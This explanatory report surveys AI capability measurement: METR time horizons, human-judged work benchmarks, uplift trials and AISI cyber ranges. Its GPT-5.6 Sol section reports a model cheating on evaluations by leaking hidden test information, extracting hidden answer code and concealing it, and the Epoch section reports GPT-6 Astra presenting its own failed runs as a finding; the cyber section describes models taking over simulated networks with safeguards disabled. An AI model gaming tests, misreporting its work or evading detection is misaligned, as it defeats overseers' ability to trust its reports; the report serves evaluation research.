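A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have helped on only about a third of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either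 always succeeded or always failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs on a task were independent and had the success rates predicted by the fitted curves.

The people METR times also start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, in METR's comparison. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, so a two-hour horizon represents less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

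METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with a clear scope and little need for outside context. METR scored them on 16 features that make real work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. In its original study of time horizons, METR found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks.

METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that a horizon summarizes results on one benchmark rather than being a fixed property of the model. In some fields the method hardly works. When METR tried it on video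 understanding, the time humans took on a task was a poor guide to how difficult it was for models.

The harness affects results even on METR's own tasks, and the developer's harness isn't always the best one for a particular test. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had a horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, although it could not run the two harnesses on exactly the same tasks.

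### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point reliably, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models were completing most of the suite, leaving few tasks that they usually failed.

METR had anticipated this, and version 1.1 of its task suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. In the old suite, it had measured times for six of the 14. Human times are hard to measure because four attempts at a 30-hour task could take three weeks of an expert's time, with no guarantee that anyone would finish.

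The next model used up most of the added measurement range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

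For example, suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 30 hours, the slope *b* is 0.8, and a model completes 80% of those tasks. Rearranging the formula gives a horizon of h = 30 · 4^(1/0.8), or about 170 hours. If the model completed 90%, the horizon would be about 470 hours. With only a handful of tasks that long, one or two results could move the estimate from one figure to the other, and both figures are far longer than any task the model attempted.

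Small decisions in the analysis also start to matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Broken tasks had already begun to limit how high a model could score. METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problem tasks, some of which required things the agent had no way of doing. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautioned that this check was biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

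### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Cheating used to have a modest effect on these estimates. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, well inside the 95% interval. The choice mattered more for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026. Its horizon was about 13 hours if cheating runs counted as successes and about 6 hours if they counted as failures.

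In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the method failed. OpenAI had given METR fairly generous access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex. It had also answered a questionnaire about risks. METR then started running its usual suite.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

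METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs removed every run on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This left little data to constrain the curve for long tasks.

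METR's usual method, which gave 11.3 hours, could underestimate a model's ability because it counts cheating as failure even when the model might have been able to work out the answer. Any cheating that the reviewers missed would have inflated the estimate. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup might have produced different numbers.

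METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol could do. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well have been right, but METR's main test could no longer support the conclusion. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared.

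METR did find some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, which made METR more confident that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with a cleaner record, since that model could simply have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, and METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

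### The trend is firmer than the numbers

METR's most quoted finding is how fast the horizon doubles. Version 1.1 gave METR a chance to compare the doubling time on two sets of tasks:

| Models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both figures in the first row use the original estimates for the oldest models, which were no longer practical to test. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

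Growth looked faster under version 1.1 partly because its estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two versions also overlap heavily. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks in common, so their agreement on rapid growth is not independent confirmation.

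Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let difficulty rise faster over some ranges of human time than others, with the same pattern for every model.

One analysis found that the typical difficulty of a task for AI hardly changes between tasks that take human experts about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so a model that improves slightly can jump across most of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

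To test their version, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. It beat a slightly improved form of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. However, most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so this criticism changes the early part of the chart much more than the recent part.

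Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also supports METR in one respect. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are doubtful. But Nguyen and Fithian simply assumed that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful. They also warn that difficulty might level off again, or rise more steeply, on tasks longer than any in the suite.

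The human times have been harder for outsiders to check. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

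It makes sense that the trend survives, because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. Suppose the horizon appears to have grown from one hour to 16, but the "16-hour" tasks really take eight. Then the horizon has doubled three times rather than four, and the true doubling time is a third longer. ErnestScribbler raises a version of this problem, which is that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks. METR's public data do not show whether it did. Many of the long tasks also have estimated times, which could contain the same kind of error.

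Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the version 1.1 data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

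Horizons are hard to forecast, even for someone who follows the data as closely as Cotra. In January 2026, Cotra's middle guess was that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative.

### Longer tasks, and tests of judgement

METR needed harder tasks and began using them in autumn 2026. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, where a program cannot simply check the answer.

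A larger update followed on 20 November from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that were more open-ended. The exponential growth had continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. Cotra had put the one-in-five upper end of the January forecast at about a working week, although the tasks have changed since then.

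The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

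One likely reason is how models are trained. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best when software can check answers quickly. By contrast, it may take months to learn whether a research question was a good choice. If this explanation is right, a suite limited to automatically marked tasks will tend to contain the kind of work that models do best.

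The models are also improving at these tasks. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This improvement is hard to compare with a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

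The gap also appears outside METR's tests. OpenAI reported that same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizons people extrapolate from METR's data at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam's comparison uses horizons projected from other benchmark scores, so it is a stronger argument against extending METR's curve to ordinary research work than against METR's measurements on its own tasks.

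## Real work judged by people

Testers need human judges to catch flaws that software usually misses, such as a chart too cluttered to read or a report that answers the wrong question. Human judging also lets testers use real jobs, with awkward file formats and loosely worded instructions, instead of tasks designed for automatic marking.

Having an expert look at every attempt is expensive, so these studies tend to have few tasks and few repeats. The results also depend partly on the judges' taste. In a related kind of study, people do the work themselves with a model's help, and the tester measures how much better or faster they become.

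Programming shows most clearly what human judges add, because people and automatic tests can assess the same code. METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency and their tendency to sometimes reject good human code, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce an acceptable fix for only about 40% of the problems.

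The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. Human programmers normally get comments on a rejected fix and try again, but METR's agents had no such chance. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how its researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes in February 2026 trying to get an AI agent to do each of three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the new site's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into the newsletter's publishing system but made up the footnotes.

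Epoch AI then expanded this into a set of 11 tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. For each task, it listed what it would expect from an employee's work and scored each model on the share of those expectations it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was happy to hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

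In November, Hong (2026) tested two next-generation models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees either, even though the two in the title lead Epoch AI's index of general ability.

Models that score 65% may be meeting the easier items, so the score doesn't mean they are about two thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. That mistake is worse than leaving a report obviously unfinished, because it would mislead a reader who trusted the report.

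Epoch AI's results come from only 11 tasks at a single workplace. If each task counts equally, one task can move the average by up to nine points. Some of the marking also reflects house style. Fable 5.1 lost to a human designer partly because its graphic was far busier than Epoch AI likes.

Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered, so the average could stay at 65% for years while models took over more and more of the office's work. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard applies only to the tasks that remained.

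### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a voice recording. Another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

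The model gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. For each project, three human judges compare this work with what the freelancer delivered and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, and nearly finished work gets no credit.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failures involved poor quality and 35.7% incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. In November, Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be 99 projects.

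Some of the early rise came from better test setups. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes mid-2026 runs with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. But a better setup was not enough by itself, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements to the software and time limit.

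Anthropic published the 41.3% score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while the earlier scores came from the benchmark's makers, with Scale running the human judging. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singled out the result among the model's launch scores as a "large and important gain". The score is comparable with the earlier ones only if human judges applied the same standard.

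The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether the client would accept the model's. The centre tuned it to match human judges' verdicts on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The automated judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, while people passed them on 6.3% and 8.3%. Its scores were two to three times as high as the human ones, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Fable 5.2's score is 2.6 times Fable 5's, so an error of this size could account for the entire difference.

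The automated judge failed because checking the work requires some of the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and current agents are bad at using that kind of software.

Human judges have limits too. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them, which sounds excellent, but almost every project failed in the early tests. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time:

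0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

So the agreement figure is weak evidence that the judges could agree on which work was good enough. It will become stronger evidence as models pass a larger share of projects. Scale Labs also gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. With 240 projects, chance alone leaves Fable 5's 15.8% uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

### "Real work" can mean very different things

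Two other benchmarks make similar claims to test economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers three highly paid ones. Brand and Burnham compared them with the Remote Labor Index in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Work | Average human time | Judge | Top score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia projects | 29 hours | Human experts | 4% |
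| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | AI model with a rubric | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% |

On both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, human experts decide whether the model did at least as well as a professional. The best models did so 74% of the time on GDPval but 4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work probably explains much of this gap. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, while Remote Labor Index projects involve videos, 3D models and other visual work, at which the AI models were much weaker. The Remote Labor Index projects also take people about four times as long.

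In all three benchmarks, the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, so it never has to ask what the client really wants or deal with a change to the brief halfway through. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide only the files the model needs, while a real employee has to find them among thousands of others. APEX-Agents deliberately adds irrelevant files. Because of these simplifications, GDPval's 74% didn't mean that models could do three quarters of office work. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead people to delegate more and spend more of their time checking the results, without whole jobs disappearing.

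### Does a model make people faster?

A randomised trial can measure what difference a model makes to the person using it. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers list tasks in their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

The result became famous, but it came from one study of a particular group of programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials would find if their effects varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. The estimates ranged from AI reducing the time taken by 55% to increasing it by 193%, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows people down on average. The original result was therefore moderate evidence of a slowdown in early 2025 and poor evidence of its size.

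METR ran a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first study were now 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

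These are the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Measuring the time spent on each task became difficult too, because programmers would start an agent and work on something else while it ran.

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking people how much AI helps them, but this introduces other problems. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is so large. Its first trial had found that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

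People may also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses a model to make ten charts in an hour. Making all ten by hand would have taken a day, but without the model the researcher would have made only one. The model greatly sped up the work, but the ten charts may be worth little more than the one. METR therefore distinguishes between speed-up on old tasks, speed-up on new tasks, and the change in the value of what people produce.

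METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design, piloted in November 2026, that avoids the recruitment problem. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

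This is the advantage of one model over another, so it doesn't show whether AI helps compared with working alone. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured result, the running time of a script, and AI tends to do well on such tasks. A 1.8-fold speed-up also wouldn't necessarily lead to 1.8 times as much research. If most of the easy improvements come in the first few hours, people who work almost twice as fast may finish the day with only a slightly better script.

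Testers also run trials to see whether models could help people do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

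The trial found no clear benefit, but it did not rule out a substantial one. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with high scores on written biology tests can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those available at the end of 2026.

### Do benchmark trends overstate ability on real work?

OpenAI has data that few outsiders could collect, because its own researchers give agents real work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running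 a finished model.

Naam thinks such data show that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's tests differed from OpenAI's internal figure by a factor of 33 and from Google's by a factor of 41. For the forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about very rapid AI progress, the factors were 111 and 114. Naam attributes these gaps to the tidiness of benchmark tasks and does not blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work at the time.

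Other evidence in this section supports this finding. Maintainers reject code that passes the tests, and the models at the top of Epoch AI's index can't meet its standard for employees. But the ratio of 33 is meaningful only if both horizons measure the same thing, and they differ in several ways.

One difference is the choice of 80%. Naam also gives an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, and puts it at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That implies an internal 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. Yet the same company's agents complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Taking 170 minutes as the middle of that range, the curve from METR's method would need a slope of:

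b = ln(4 / 0.85) / ln(170 / 12) ≈ 0.58

(The 4 and 0.85 are the odds of success at 80% and 46%.) This slope is much flatter than the 0.82 calculated earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's tasks. On the flatter curve, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. If the extrapolated METR curve had kept the 0.82 slope, its 50% horizon would be about 36 hours. The gap at 50% would then be about 17-fold, or half as large as at 80%. These figures are rough, but they show how much the ratio depends on the chosen success rate.

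A likely reason for the flat curve is that some real tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam's critics have raised. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, or leave out a file the agent needs. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. Suppose 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones, or odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a slope of 0.82, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.4.

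The human times may not match either, since METR's come from people new to the code and a researcher at OpenAI would usually know it already. If the researcher needed a third of the newcomer's time, the same task would count as three hours for METR and one hour for OpenAI. Together with the impossible tasks, this difference in timing would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about twofold, with no change in what the agent could do.

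Both of those numbers are hypothetical, and there is also a bias in the other direction. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes the tasks in OpenAI's data as "delegated", and researchers probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to do badly. The success rate on all of their work could be well below 46%.

Real work may not have a single time horizon. On the Remote Labor Index, models did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided against using time horizons. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they could finish in minutes some coding that takes a person hours. Horizons also differ widely between skills. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A 33-fold gap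 between two collections of tasks is therefore not very surprising.

Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate how much real work models can do, but his ratios are a poor guide to the size of the gap. His claim that progress on real work is far slower than the charts suggest is less well supported. He bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew slowly between June and October. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, multiplying the odds of success by about 2.9. With a slope of 0.82, that would correspond to a horizon 3.6 times as long after seven months, close to the 3.9 times implied by the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's newer tasks.

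Both patterns could be real if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Those failures would matter much more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised than to a researcher who can check the result and try again. Faster agents also don't speed up research by the same amount. In a September post under the same title, OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so its overall pace would probably lag behind such measurements.

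## Simulated cyberattacks

Breaking into a company network can take a skilled person hours or days, like many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But testers don't need a panel of judges to mark the result, because they can check whether the model gained control of the network. This has let outsiders closely track how well AI models can hack. That ability has grown so fast that in December 2026 AISI reported two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulation the first time it was used.

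### How a cyber range works

A capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill at a time. AISI has 96 such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little security knowledge could manage the easiest, while the hardest, expert-level tasks require ten or more years of experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

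A cyber range is a simulated network. Experts set up its computers, services and weaknesses so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The model starts with access to the network and a goal, and has to work out how to achieve that goal.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts how many steps a model completes before the token budget runs out.

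Linking the steps makes a range much harder than the separate tasks in it. If a model gets past each step with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing all 32 is *q*^32. A model that is 90% reliable at each step would finish about 3% of its runs, compared with 27% at 96% reliability and 72% at 99%. This calculation is rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump in ability.

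A score doesn't show why a model stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the model may lack the skill for the next step, or may be unable to plan and keep track of such a long job. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

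### The first complete takeovers

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven incomplete attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. gentic.news reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three. The disagreement hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to separate models with such similar results. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

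A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. This difference could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### Zero Energy

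The Last Ones was becoming too easy, and AISI had deliberately left a route through it. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing its next major test, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has many standard defences, including automated protection on its computers, and AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

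AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models in the title succeeded in every completed run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but chance can't explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol. The Astra runs also help in interpreting Sol's failures, because they proved that the range could be completed, which wasn't guaranteed without a planted route. Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

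Besides applying known methods, the two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

Three conditions limit what the result shows. First, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The runs therefore show what the models can do for someone who has special access or has got past the safeguards, as AISI's own testers did with GPT-5.5. They do not show what an ordinary user could get the public version to do.

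Second, nobody was defending the network. The automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder and responding.

The third condition resulted from a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over such a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the outside. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access, so the error matters less when comparing the two ranges. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

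Some smaller unrealistic features also made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on it took 5 hours 18 minutes. Thesis9 corrects some news reports that compared these two times and said the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

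### How effort sets the apparent limit

These results depend heavily on how long AISI let the models work. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Its quickest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the same average price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, but AISI might have recorded no successes if it had capped runs at 10 million tokens.

AISI had earlier found that a tenfold larger token budget improved results by up to 59%. That gain is modest relative to the extra spending, but an attacker needs no extra skill to obtain it. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so its average of 22 steps depended partly on where AISI chose to stop.

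AISI found that raising the cap also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. This could happen if newer models make better use of a long run while older ones get stuck early, however high the cap is. A low cap would then hide much of the difference between them.

The harness also matters more in long runs. A model can't fit 100 million tokens in its context window, so the harness determines what stays. If it deletes the oldest material, the model may lose information about the network or repeat ideas it has already ruled out. GPT-5.5's better results with OpenAI's context-preserving harness fit this explanation.

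The consultancy Booz Allen ran into the same problem when it ranked models by their ability to attack. The firm argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because an attacker uses the model with a harness and tools. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, a better harness overturned the firm's original order. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has a commercial interest in alarming results, but AISI's and OpenAI's findings support it on this point.

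### What a successful attack costs

A success rate is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know what each run costs. OpenAI wants testers to also report the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate.

Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* shows why this is often the better measure. On three of the security company's tasks, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. Each run cost about $2, so the expected cost of a success was between about $3 and $7. Even at the 30% rate, five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Irregular therefore counts such tasks as solved. When it gave models a wider area to search, the cost rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

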